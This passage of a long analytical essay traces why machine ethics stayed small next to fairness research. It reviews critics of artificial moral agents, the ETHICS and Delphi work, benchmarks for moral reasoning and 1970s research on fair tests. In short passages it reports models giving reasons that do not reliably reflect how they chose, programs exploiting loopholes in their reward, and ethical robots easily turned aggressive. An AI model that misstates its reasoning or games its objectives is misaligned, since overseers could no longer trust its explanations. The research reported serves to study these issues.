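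Research has not shrunk in response. Submissions to FAccT kept rising through 2026. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) gives acceptance rates of 24% for 2024 and 27% for 2025, and the rate reached 33% in 2026. More than half of the papers submitted in 2025 listed evaluation as one of their areas, and it was the main area of 115 of the 325 papers accepted in 2026. Evaluation covers much more than fairness metrics, so fairness research may be growing more slowly than the conference.

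At least in 2025 and 2026, demand for a place to publish grew faster than the FAccT conference. FAccT needed nearly 2,800 reviews in 2026, but its pool of reviewers had shrunk from almost 700 the year before. The organisers recommended that their successors start recruiting reviewers early.

The cuts may affect research later. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2022 hoping to join one of these teams would finish in 2027, so a shortage of jobs could discourage new students well before it reduces the number of papers.

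## Did criticism hold back machine ethics more than fairness?

Machine ethics had opponents almost from the start, and some of them thought nobody should build artificial moral agents. If their arguments put off students and funders, criticism could help explain why the field stayed small. But fairness research had severe critics too and grew anyway, so this explanation works only if the criticism of machine ethics was stronger, came at a worse time or did more damage.

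### Do robots need moral reasoning?

The main argument for artificial moral agents has two premises: robots will increasingly act in situations where people could get hurt, and a robot in such a situation needs to reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, accept the first premise and reject the second. One of their examples is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from a caller's speech and breathing whether he is at risk of a heart attack. Lives may depend on Corti, but a human operator makes the decision, so the program does not need to reason about ethics. They add that if a risk of harm were enough, every fridge and kettle with an internet connection would need moral reasoning, because hackers could use these appliances to steal personal data.

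They propose instead making robots safe, as manufacturers already do with lawnmowers and lift doors, and calling them "safe robots". They worry that the word "moral" may lead users to believe that a robot cares about them.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when protecting one person endangers another, or when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. If there is no time to ask a human, the robot has to make the judgment.

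*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) offers a better example. Eight machine ethicists and commentators, including the Andersons and Alan Winfield, each answer the critics separately. Fabio Fossa imagines a robot carer that keeps feeding a very ill patient of sound mind after she decides to stop eating. The feeding doesn't injure her, so the robot is perfectly safe, but it is arguably doing something wrong.

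Fossa's example is a convincing argument that safety is not enough, but it does not show that the robot itself must reason morally. Engineers could program it to stop whenever a competent patient refuses food, and then the engineers would have done the moral reasoning. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, says today's care robots can work this way. He thinks machines will need explicit moral reasoning only when they can learn about any subject and move around freely. If he is right, machine ethicists started a sound project long before anyone needed it.

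Part of the dispute is about what the term "artificial moral agent" covers. Formosa and Ryan would apply it to a driverless car that, in an unavoidable crash, counted the pedestrians in each lane and swerved towards the smaller group to maximise happiness. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version of such a car now. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could describe the same car as an ordinary machine with a controversial setting.

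### Would people trust such a machine?

Machine ethicists also argued that complex robots will meet situations their designers did not foresee, and that people will have more trust in robots that can handle them ethically. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that designers can restrict where a robot works. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but it endangers no one because it only plays Go. They also find it inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and still expect people to trust it.

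In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons reply that their robots act on a principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree, and that anyone can inspect both the principle and the cases. This removes much of the inconsistency, since people can know which principle a robot will follow even if they don't know what situations it will meet. Winfield points out that nobody had run field trials to test whether people would trust such a robot, and he doubts that trust would depend on a robot's ethics. He thinks an elderly person would benefit more from being able to ask her robot what it would do if she fell.

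Another proposed benefit is that a moral robot could refuse to help people do wrong. The critics object that such a robot would also limit people's freedom in cases where the right answer is unclear. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's breath tester prevents the engine from starting. In a milder example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

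The defenders disagree about what to do in these cases. Adam Poulsen would never give a breath tester moral discretion, because either choice could injure someone. Erica Neely says that a robot meant to protect its owner's health should probably refuse the request for wine, while one meant only to fetch things should obey. She adds that the wine might do more good than harm in palliative care. The Andersons would have the robot weigh its duties and consider the doctor's instructions. These answers are all sensible, but an engineer would have to choose between them to decide what a moral robot should do.

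### Whose morality, and with what risks?

Some machine ethicists hoped that machines would reason about morality better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that this hope assumes a standard of moral truth that nobody has established. If a machine discovered a new moral truth, people would have to accept it on faith. They also warn that people who leave moral decisions to machines may become worse at making them, an effect called *moral deskilling*.

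In Poulsen and colleagues, Rosas replies that machines can start from what most people already accept, such as human rights. Neely adds that people have to act before philosophers settle every question. On the worry that relying on machines would weaken people's own moral skills, she says that owning a calculator does not stop her from doing some arithmetic herself. Formosa and Ryan take this deskilling more seriously and recommend caution in care work, but they say a single machine in a laboratory does not pose that danger.

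Finally, the critics challenge the claim that building moral machines will improve our understanding of morality. They argue that human moral judgment depends on emotions and circumstances, so a program based on ethical theory reveals little about it. This is a reasonable point about psychology, but the Andersons mainly wanted to find gaps and contradictions in ethical theory, which they could do regardless of how people actually think. Of all the reasons for machine ethics, this one holds up best against the criticism, but it is also the least likely to interest a company because it doesn't require a product.

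Other critics asked what would happen if the research succeeded. In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that no such system could guarantee ethical behaviour, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He thought even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good outcomes for society. Neely responds to demands for perfection by noting that humans make moral mistakes too, but this does not address Brundage's point about society. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), Stephen Cave and colleagues described four risks: ethical machines might fail or become unethical, they might push aside the values of people who did not design them, engineers might create machines that can themselves be wronged, and humans might lose some of their moral agency.

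Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested part of the first risk. In three experiments, they found it easy to make an ethical robot behave competitively or even aggressively. Winfield later said that the change took less than one line of code, because a few lines contained all the robot's ethical rules. A robot that predicts how a person might come to harm, in order to prevent it, already has much of the information it would need to cause that harm. Winfield thinks ethical robots are unusually vulnerable to tampering because the effects of corrupting their ethical rules could be so dangerous. He and Vanderelst still support building them, but conclude that engineers alone cannot prevent misuse and that governments need to legislate.

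*Moral zombies* raises the more basic objection that algorithms cannot be moral agents, however well they imitate them. The Andersons had already conceded most of this. They ask only that a machine behave in an ethically responsible way, and they would rather it had no emotions, because emotions often lead people to behave badly.

### The case against fairness research

The best-known attack on fairness research as a project is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and four co-authors. They describe five "traps" for researchers who study a model apart from the people and institutions around it. A company that uses a classifier to choose whom to interview could fall into all of them:

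- *Framing*: the researcher equalises the shortlist but ignores the managers who conduct the interviews and may still hire mostly men.
- *Portability*: the company reuses the method to screen tenants, where mistakes have different consequences.
- *Formalism*: the researcher treats a formula as the whole meaning of fairness, although rejected applicants may care more about a chance to challenge the decision.
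- *Ripple effect*: managers change how they work once they have the classifier, for instance by no longer reading the applications it rejects.
- *Solutionism*: nobody asks whether the company should use a classifier at all.

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) quotes Selbst and his co-authors as saying that abstraction makes fairness methods "ineffective, inaccurate, and sometimes dangerously misguided". A better fairness metric would not answer this criticism, because the problem is studying the classifier alone.

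Critics also complain that measurable principles draw attention away from those that are harder to measure. Guidelines on AI ethics almost always mention fairness, privacy and explainability, which engineers can turn into technical tasks. They seldom mention the environmental cost of AI or the working conditions of the people who label its training data. Machine ethics, which had no accepted measure of success, may have lost attention in the same way.

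Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how far researchers engage with the people whom AI harms. They examined 526 papers from the first four years of FAccT and AIES, and two people independently scored most of them. They found that 40% of the papers did not mention any effect of algorithms on people and that another 31% mentioned unequal effects only in passing. Many papers used the COMPAS data to make predictions of reoffending fairer without discussing why American society treats some groups as more likely to offend. Birhane and colleagues argue that improving such predictions helps maintain a punitive system.

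The 40% figure makes fairness research look worse than it was. At AIES, 161 of 319 papers (50%) mentioned no effect on people, compared with 52 of 207 (25%) at FAccT. AIES also published machine ethics, and a paper on how a robot might follow social norms could easily be counted among these without omitting anything relevant to its topic. The scorers read only each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections, so they may also have missed effects discussed in the middle.

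### How each field responded

Engagement with harmed groups increased over the period. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of papers with medium or strong engagement rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021, while the share that mentioned no effect on people fell from 61% to 29%. It would be easy to credit the critics with this, but about half of the fall came from a change in the mix of papers. FAccT published 16 of the 97 papers in 2018 and 81 of the 180 in 2021. If each conference had kept its 2018 rate, the overall share in 2021 would have been:

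(99 × 57/81 + 81 × 2/16) / 180 = 44%

The rest of the fall came from AIES, where the share dropped from 70% to 34%. At FAccT it rose from 12% to 22%, although the 12% represents only two papers. Critics may have influenced AIES authors, but the American protests against police racism in 2020 may have too.

The clearer sign that fairness researchers absorbed criticism is who wrote it and where they published it. Selbst had co-written the article on discrimination law that helped launch the field. Sorelle Friedler, one of his co-authors on the critical paper, had helped turn the four-fifths rule into an algorithm and had co-chaired the programme committee of the first FAT*, the conference where their paper appeared a year later. In 2022, FAccT published Birhane and colleagues' study and one by Laufer and colleagues, who had asked people connected with the conference for their most important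 criticisms of its research. Respondents generally thought the research had less effect on the world than they had expected, and wanted researchers to work more closely with the people who use AI systems or live with the results.

These criticisms of fairness research also gave researchers new work. Someone worried about the framing trap can observe the interviews that follow a shortlist and record who gets hired. A researcher who concludes that courts should stop using risk scores can still publish that conclusion as fairness research. But an engineer persuaded by van Wynsberghe and Robbins that robots do not need moral reasoning has no reason to build an artificial moral agent.

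However, many critics of machine ethics stopped short of calling for the field to end. Vanderelst and Winfield, who presented their paper at AIES in 2018, worked in the field themselves. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* calls for caution and invites supporters to explain how their goals could be achieved. Even van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked for a moratorium only on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, so that academics could continue to study the subject. But they also wrote that the best course was "to simply not do it".

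### Did criticism keep machine ethics small?

Many of the best-known critiques appeared too late to keep the field small in its first decade. Brundage published in 2014, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins in 2018, the last year covered by Tolmeijer and colleagues' count of machine ethics papers.

Some critics started earlier. In 2008 Joanna Bryson argued that robots should remain tools in human service, and Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argued that responsibility should stay with people. That year Drew McDermott also gave a conference paper called *Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI*. The founders did not ignore him. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* includes passages from his paper, according to a note in Tavani (2011), *Can we Develop Artificial Agents Capable of Making Good Moral Decisions?* In 2009 Ryan Tonkens suggested that the billions needed to develop moral machines might do more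 good in health care or education. Formosa and Ryan reply that one could say this about almost any research.

Machine ethics grew after these early attacks. Tolmeijer and colleagues counted about three times as many papers a year from 2014 to 2018 as in the ten years before. The field might have grown faster without the criticism, but there is no sign that critics stopped it.

Criticism did not end the field's funding either. The US Navy announced its $7.5 million grant in 2014, six years after the first of these objections. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote partly because they were troubled by how much funding and media attention the field was getting. The moratorium they proposed could not have had much effect, because there was no commercial development to stop. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield says that such development "has not started at all" and describes the existing explicit ethical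 agents as a handful of laboratory prototypes.

Criticism could also have made the field look smaller than it was, because keyword searches miss papers that call machines safe instead of moral, as engineers were advised to do. Nobody seems to have counted how many engineers took that advice.

The eight defenders in the exchange agreed only that the research was worthwhile. They disagreed about every reason for building artificial moral agents, a weakness the critics had not created. Winfield sided with the critics on whether such machines are inevitable and whether they would increase public trust. Fairness researchers disagreed just as much about what fairness means, but most could point to the same cases, such as COMPAS, to explain why they were working on it. Having a shared reason for the work may have mattered more to a student choosing between the fields than any single objection, but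 confirming this would require a survey of people who considered machine ethics and chose something else.

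## What happened once machine ethics had benchmarks and deployed language models?

By 2018, machine ethicists had described 48 machines but had no benchmark for comparing them, few systems that learned from data and no commercial products. Within four years, researchers had assembled more than a million moral judgments and trained a language model on them, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which soon had millions of users. If machine ethics had stayed small because it lacked benchmarks, systems that learned from data and commercial products, it should have grown once these existed.

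### A test made of clear cases

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether a language model can predict ordinary moral judgments. They presented it as progress on machine ethics and cited Moor. The dataset has five tasks:

- *Justice*: judge whether a reason for treating someone differently is acceptable, or whether a person deserves what the scenario claims.
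- *Virtue ethics*: say whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour. A man who holds a lift door open for a stranger is polite.
- *Deontology*: judge whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable. Someone who doesn't want to walk a friend's dog can point out that it went out half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours never walk theirs.
- *Utilitarianism*: rank two events by how pleasant they are for the person involved.
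- *Commonsense morality*: say whether the narrator clearly should not have done something.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided moral disagreement by leaving out dilemmas and divisive topics such as capital punishment. They then had several paid workers relabel each example and discarded any on which the workers disagreed too much. The survey of the 48 machines, published the same year, had recommended much the same approach. The resulting data reflected a narrow range of opinion, since it all came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

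The Andersons' calculation needs a number for the intensity of every pleasure. The utilitarian task in ETHICS avoids this by having people say only which of two events is more pleasant. The model learns a function U such that U(s₁) > U(s₂) whenever people judged event s₁ more pleasant than event s₂. But it does not add up the effects on everyone involved, so it learns what people enjoy, not what a utilitarian would do.

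The language models of 2020 did poorly on ETHICS even after training on part of it, though Hendrycks and colleagues found the results promising. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) warned that newer models were approaching the maximum scores on benchmarks of moral values, and that some might have seen the test questions during training.

### A model trained on 1.7 million judgments

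In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a web program that gave moral verdicts on whatever people typed in. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper about Delphi, describes its training data as 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. The team took these judgments from existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS.

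In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training Delphi to respond to a situation with a short verdict. They started from a version of a Google language model that some of them had earlier helped train on questions about common sense. The model had 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Delphi's verdicts could change with small details. Its verdicts were that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong.

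Delphi has a bottom-up design on a scale that nobody had in 2005. Jiang and colleagues justify it by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for shared moral principles by collecting many people's judgments about many cases. Rawls later held that we must also use principles of justice to correct those judgments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi lacks this correction, and they tested two hybrid designs as possible ways to add it.

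Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of the examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3, two of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to teach morality to AI systems explicitly. But the comparison favours Delphi, because only Delphi had been trained on these crowdworkers' labels. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% once the researchers included some examples in its instructions, so much of its deficit probably came from instructions that didn't show what kind of answer was expected. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

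Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi had pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures. Its training judgments came mainly from educated white Americans. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first Delphi paper, argues that Delphi is trained to estimate the probability that a crowdworker would give a particular judgment about a situation. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the results of polling those crowdworkers. In their later article, Jiang and colleagues claim little more than this, describing Delphi as a system for predicting the judgments of US participants.

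Delphi could respond to far more situations than MedEthEx. But unlike MedEthEx, it did not produce a principle that people could read, so it was a step backwards by the Andersons' standard.

### Do larger models judge more like people?

Commercial language models then made this research much easier, because researchers could test a machine's moral judgments without building the machine. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 models and model settings on up to 10,000 driverless-car dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website.

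For each model, Takemoto calculated how much nine factors, such as a person's age or social status, changed the chance that the model would spare someone. If a model spares young people 30 percentage points more often than old people in otherwise similar scenarios, its age effect is 0.3. He then measured the distance between the model's nine effects (m) and those of the website's visitors (h):

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

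The distance from human opinion shrank as models grew, roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters. Since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79, a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models, and Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of the size of commercial ones.

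A smaller distance does not always mean better behaviour. The German commission's rules require cars to ignore age, but a model that did so would be further from the website's visitors than one that shared some of their preference for the young. Takemoto thinks the dilemmas have no objective answer. He measures agreement with what people prefer and does not claim that the visitors were right.

### Can there be a moral benchmark?

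In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argued that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical a system is. They kept the argument in the version they published in 2025, after Delphi and several other moral datasets had appeared.

They argue in part that dilemmas, which philosophers use because moral theories disagree about them, have no correct answer to test against. Polling the public does not supply one, because a survey measures what people think a car should do, which may differ from what it should do.

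They also object more generally that anyone who claims to measure how ethical a system is must assume *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what people think. Philosophers disagree about whether moral realism is true. If it is false, there is no ground truth for a benchmark to use.

Even if there are moral facts, LaCroix and Luccioni add, no dataset can cover every situation a machine might meet. In an unfamiliar situation, a chess program may lose a game, but a self-driving car or a care robot may injure someone. They also worry that companies will advertise a product with a high score as more ethical than its rivals. Fairness research has already had a similar problem with Pymetrics, which paid for an audit and then used it in its marketing.

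The criticism about dilemmas doesn't apply to ETHICS, which contains none, but the one about moral realism does if a high score is supposed to mean that a model is right. However, a benchmark can measure agreement with a stated group of people without assuming that the group is right, and LaCroix and Luccioni accept that there may be facts about social conventions. They object that researchers usually claim to measure more than that. They recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", so that researchers have to say whose values they mean.

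The argument about rare situations seems too broad, since it would also apply to tests of a driverless car's vision, none of which covers every road. The argument is still a good reason not to rely on one score when deciding whether to sell a product.

LaCroix and Luccioni's objection limits what researchers can conclude from a moral benchmark, but it would not stop a field from growing around one. Fairness research grew even though researchers could not agree on what justice requires.

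### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

Another response is to stop grading models on their verdicts. Reasonable people may disagree about whether a nurse should report a patient who has stopped taking his medicine, but a test can still check whether an answer addresses the patient's privacy, the danger to his health and whether he understands that danger.

*MoReBench* (2025) applies this idea to 1,000 moral dilemmas. According to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), professional philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each one. The schemes for the 500 published dilemmas each have 10 to 30 criteria, weighted by importance. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Leading models satisfied only about 60–75% of the philosophers' schemes.

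Zhu and Lazar, both philosophers, thought this result too pessimistic. An essay on a dilemma has to select and organise its points, so it may omit something that the writer knows. They therefore gave models the philosophers' own task of writing a marking scheme, and checked how many of the philosophers' points each model's scheme included. They did this for 100 dilemmas:

| Model | Score for an analysis of the dilemma | Share of the philosophers' points in its own marking scheme |
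|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also report that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's rule that rubrics should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. In another comparison, they found 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' schemes and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'.

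This is good evidence that the original scores were too low, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. The last four models in the table are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their analyses scored about 15 points below those of the three leading models. In the marking-scheme test, the gap shrank to about three points, and Mistral 7B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test probably measures whether a model can list the usual considerations. Weighing them is harder, and Zhu and Lazar accept that it is a separate ability.

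Galatolo and colleagues tried to test the steps of an argument more directly. Their benchmark, AMAeval, requires a model to turn an abstract value into a rule for a particular situation, then check whether the likely consequences of each action fit the rule. For example, respect for autonomy might become "do not hide the medicine in the patient's food". The models they tested, which anyone can download, varied widely in performance and were weakest at *abductive* reasoning, inferring a plausible explanation or premise that the facts do not strictly imply.

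### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Marking the reasoning, unlike marking verdicts, can give a model credit for a good argument that had little to do with how it reached its verdict.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. They sorted the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the responses fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people, and even the smallest model mostly reasoned at that level. Some models argued from high principles and then chose an action that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning but little of the reasoning itself.

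Their evidence for this is mixed. Most models' stated reasons broadly agreed with their choices. The training data also probably included a lot of philosophy about these dilemmas, so high-minded answers were unsurprising.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) give a more specific reason for doubt in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*. They tested models on 640 trolley-style cases and varied whether the model explained itself before or after choosing whom to save. Explanations written beforehand relied more on duties and rights, while those written afterwards relied more on consequences. If the kind of reasons a model gives for the same cases depends on when it explains itself, at least some of those reasons do not reliably show how it chose.

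*Black Box Deployed*, by the philosopher Brophy (2025), accepts this and argues that the older standards for artificial moral agents are obsolete. Brophy thinks researchers who follow Moor and the Andersons cannot expect to extract a principle from a language model, so they should judge it by its behaviour, sensitivity to context and response to correction. His argument is practical, but it gives up the link between principle and action that the founders cared about most. The Andersons' reminder robot, for example, used their principle to determine when to give a reminder.

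### Companies write down their models' values

The makers of language models had to decide how their products should behave long before these disputes were settled, and several of them wrote down what they decided.

In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a training method called Constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against written principles and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, the model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and further training rewards the kind of answer it picks. Anthropic published the principles for its chatbot, Claude, in 2023, including some from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it replaced them with a much longer document that sets out values and explains the reasons for them.

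OpenAI has published its own document, the Model Spec, since 2024. Unlike the rules for Asimov's robots, it specifies whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the company that builds a product on the model, then the user's instructions.

This is machine ethics in practice. The documents set out values and priorities, and the trained model has to apply them to cases nobody foresaw, much like the hybrid design that machine ethicists described in 2005. If a user asks Claude to help persuade her father to accept an operation he has refused, Claude may have to weigh his health against his right to decide, as MedEthEx did. Unlike MedEthEx, Claude gets such questions from users outside a laboratory.

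The documents also depart from what the founders wanted. Moor's explicit ethical agent works out what is right and acts on it. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should generally not undermine human oversight, even when its own ethical judgment favors doing so, at least during the current period of AI development. Anthropic wants a model that can work out what is right but does not resist if people stop or correct it, because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing.

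It is hard to tell how well this works. Nobody can list every case such a document covers, the way the Andersons could list their 18. Brophy also doubts that this kind of training gives a model a consistent grasp of ethics.

### Machine ethics or AI alignment?

Most people who do this work would call it AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems act in line with people's intentions or values. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) compared the two fields in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* because people had begun to use their names interchangeably.

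They see machine ethics and alignment research as getting their standards from different places. Machine ethicists usually start from a moral theory and try to build an agent that follows it. Alignment researchers tend to start from the fact that people disagree, and look for values that many of them share or a fair procedure for choosing. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Much alignment research is not about ethics. For example, a program that earns a high reward by exploiting a loophole in its instructions is an alignment problem even in a video game.

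Machine ethics overlaps with alignment where alignment researchers want a system to follow moral norms. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite Delphi as work presented as belonging to both fields. They conclude that neither field is closer to producing ethical behaviour, and that each could learn from the other.

They describe the connection between alignment and ethics as rather weak, but it may be stronger than that. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, reports comparisons of ethical theories throughout the alignment literature. It adds that consequentialism has thrived in machine learning, where training maximises a score, while attempts to implement virtue ethics have barely begun. Earlier machine ethicists favoured duties and rules, which were easier to write in logic. In both periods, the dominant technique seems to have influenced which moral theory researchers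 chose.

Recent authors differ in how much they draw on the older field. Brophy, LaCroix and Luccioni, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik, who write about the project of moral machines as a whole, all cite its founders. Those who run experiments cite them less. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Moor, but the introductions and literature reviews by Zhu and Lazar and by Kasat and colleagues do not mention Moor, the Andersons, or Wallach and Allen. Zhu and Lazar cover the attempts to program moral theories by hand in part of one sentence. Six papers are too few to establish a pattern, and a citation analysis might find stronger links.

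### Did the field stay small?

Anyone who counts the papers presented as machine ethics will probably conclude that the field is still small. Vishwanath and Slavkovik see more work in the field that uses machine learning, but they give no figures, and the AI Index has no category for machine ethics among its responsible AI topics.

The question that machine ethicists asked has become much more popular. Zhu and Lazar cite 12 studies in their review of benchmarks for moral reasoning, 11 of them from 2024 or later. The list is selective and favours recent work, but only ten papers on building moral machines appeared in the whole field in the busiest year covered by the older survey. Large companies now employ people to write down what their models should value and to train the models accordingly.

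The second reading is more convincing if it leaves out most of alignment. Research that stops a program from exploiting loopholes does not make it take moral considerations into account. ETHICS, Delphi and Anthropic's constitution are about whether and how a machine can do that, whatever the work is called.

Researchers had a large shared dataset, ETHICS, by 2020, but nearly all the studies on Zhu and Lazar's list came after ChatGPT made language models a mass product. Fairness research had a similar delay between its first metrics and its rapid growth. Researchers who were new to the question machine ethics had posed could test models that companies had built for other purposes. The studies described here test those models rather than any of the 48 machines.

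## Which comparisons separate the causes from one another?

Machine ethics and fairness research differ in every proposed cause, so comparing only these two fields cannot show which cause mattered. By about 2018 fairness researchers had shared metrics, famous cases of harm, anti-discrimination law, their own conference, methods that worked with ordinary classifiers, and companies and agencies that would pay for the work. Machine ethicists had a weaker version of each, or nothing. The two fields would look the way they do if only the metrics had mattered, or only the law, or the law and the conference together. There are 63 ways to pick one or more of six causes (2⁶ − 1), and the contrast between the two fields fits all of them.

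Other fields can help separate these causes if they had some of them and lacked others. Three such fields are research on fair tests in the 1960s and 1970s, on discrimination in data mining from 2008 onward, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier.

### Mill's two methods

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways to find a cause by comparing cases. Suppose several guests fall ill after a wedding. If the fish is the only thing they all ate, the fish is the likely cause. Mill called this the *method of agreement*. If two guests ate the same meal except that one also had the fish, and only that guest fell ill, the fish is again the likely cause. This is the *method of difference*, which Mill considered stronger because everything except the fish stays the same.

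Research fields never match that closely. Mill thought his methods would fail for politics and society, where many causes act together and the same effect can arise in several ways. There are also too few cases to compare. Counting the general boom in machine learning, there are seven possible causes, which can combine in 128 ways, but only five fields.

With so few cases, these comparisons are better at ruling out claims than proving them. If a field had a proposed cause and still stayed small, that cause was not enough on its own, and if another field grew without it, it was not necessary. Either way, the cause may still have helped a field grow when other causes were also present.

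### Fair tests, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by most larger employers and by universities that received federal money. People soon asked whether the tests these institutions used were discriminatory. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed.

The complaints concerned real tests. In 1964 an examiner for an Illinois state commission found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant who had taken its five-minute screening test. The state's supreme court later found that Myart had passed, and declined to rule on whether the test was fair. In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests. In 1974 the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, demanded a moratorium on tests not corrected for cultural bias.

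Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, published the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. She defined a test as biased for a group if a single formula, used to predict every student's grades from their test scores, consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for that group's members. She checked the SAT, a college entrance test, at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. To learn the students' race, she had to combine an admissions office's records, a list of black students from the NAACP, and class photographs.

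Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that her definition ignored how errors differ between groups with different base rates. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people qualified should be the same in every group. In the earlier hiring example, the ratio is 0.75 for both groups (375/500 for group A and 150/200 for group B), so the classifier passes. Two years later Nancy Cole proposed that qualified people should have the same chance of selection in every group, and Robert Linn described equal precision without endorsing it. Thorndike's ratio is the true positive rate divided by the precision (0.6/0.8 = 0.75), so any selection that meets both Cole's condition and the one Linn described also meets Thorndike's.

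Fairness researchers later arrived at many of the same definitions:

| Test research | Nearest definition in machine learning |
|---|---|
| Guion (1966): people equally likely to succeed in a job should be equally likely to get it | A special case of individual fairness |
| Darlington (1971): no correlation between group and score | Roughly demographic parity |
| Cole (1973) | Equal opportunity |
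| Linn (1973) | Equal precision |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Equalized odds |

Test researchers also had an impossibility result. Let g be the correlation between a person's group and actual performance, and v the correlation between test score and performance, which measures how well the test predicts. Richard Darlington worked out what correlation between group and score each definition of fairness requires:

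- Cleary's definition: g/v
- Thorndike's definition: g
- A definition on which group affects the score only through performance: g × v
- A definition on which group and score are unrelated: 0

If g is 0.2 and v is 0.5, the required correlations are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly (v = 1) or the groups perform equally well (g = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions for risk scores 45 years later. Darlington's formulas also show that, oddly, a worse test may be more closely tied to group and still count as fair under Cleary's definition. If v falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the correlation that definition requires doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

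In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fairness. Research on quantitative definitions seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found an agreed way to tell whether a test was fair. Some researchers had already concluded that mathematics could not settle what counted as fair. Linn wrote that each definition contained hidden value judgments. Petersen and Novick thought that equalising statistics across groups could legitimise the discrimination it was meant to correct, and wanted institutions to weigh the social benefits of their choices directly. Hutchinson and Mitchell think that interest died out as the work became disconnected from the practical needs of society, politics and the law.

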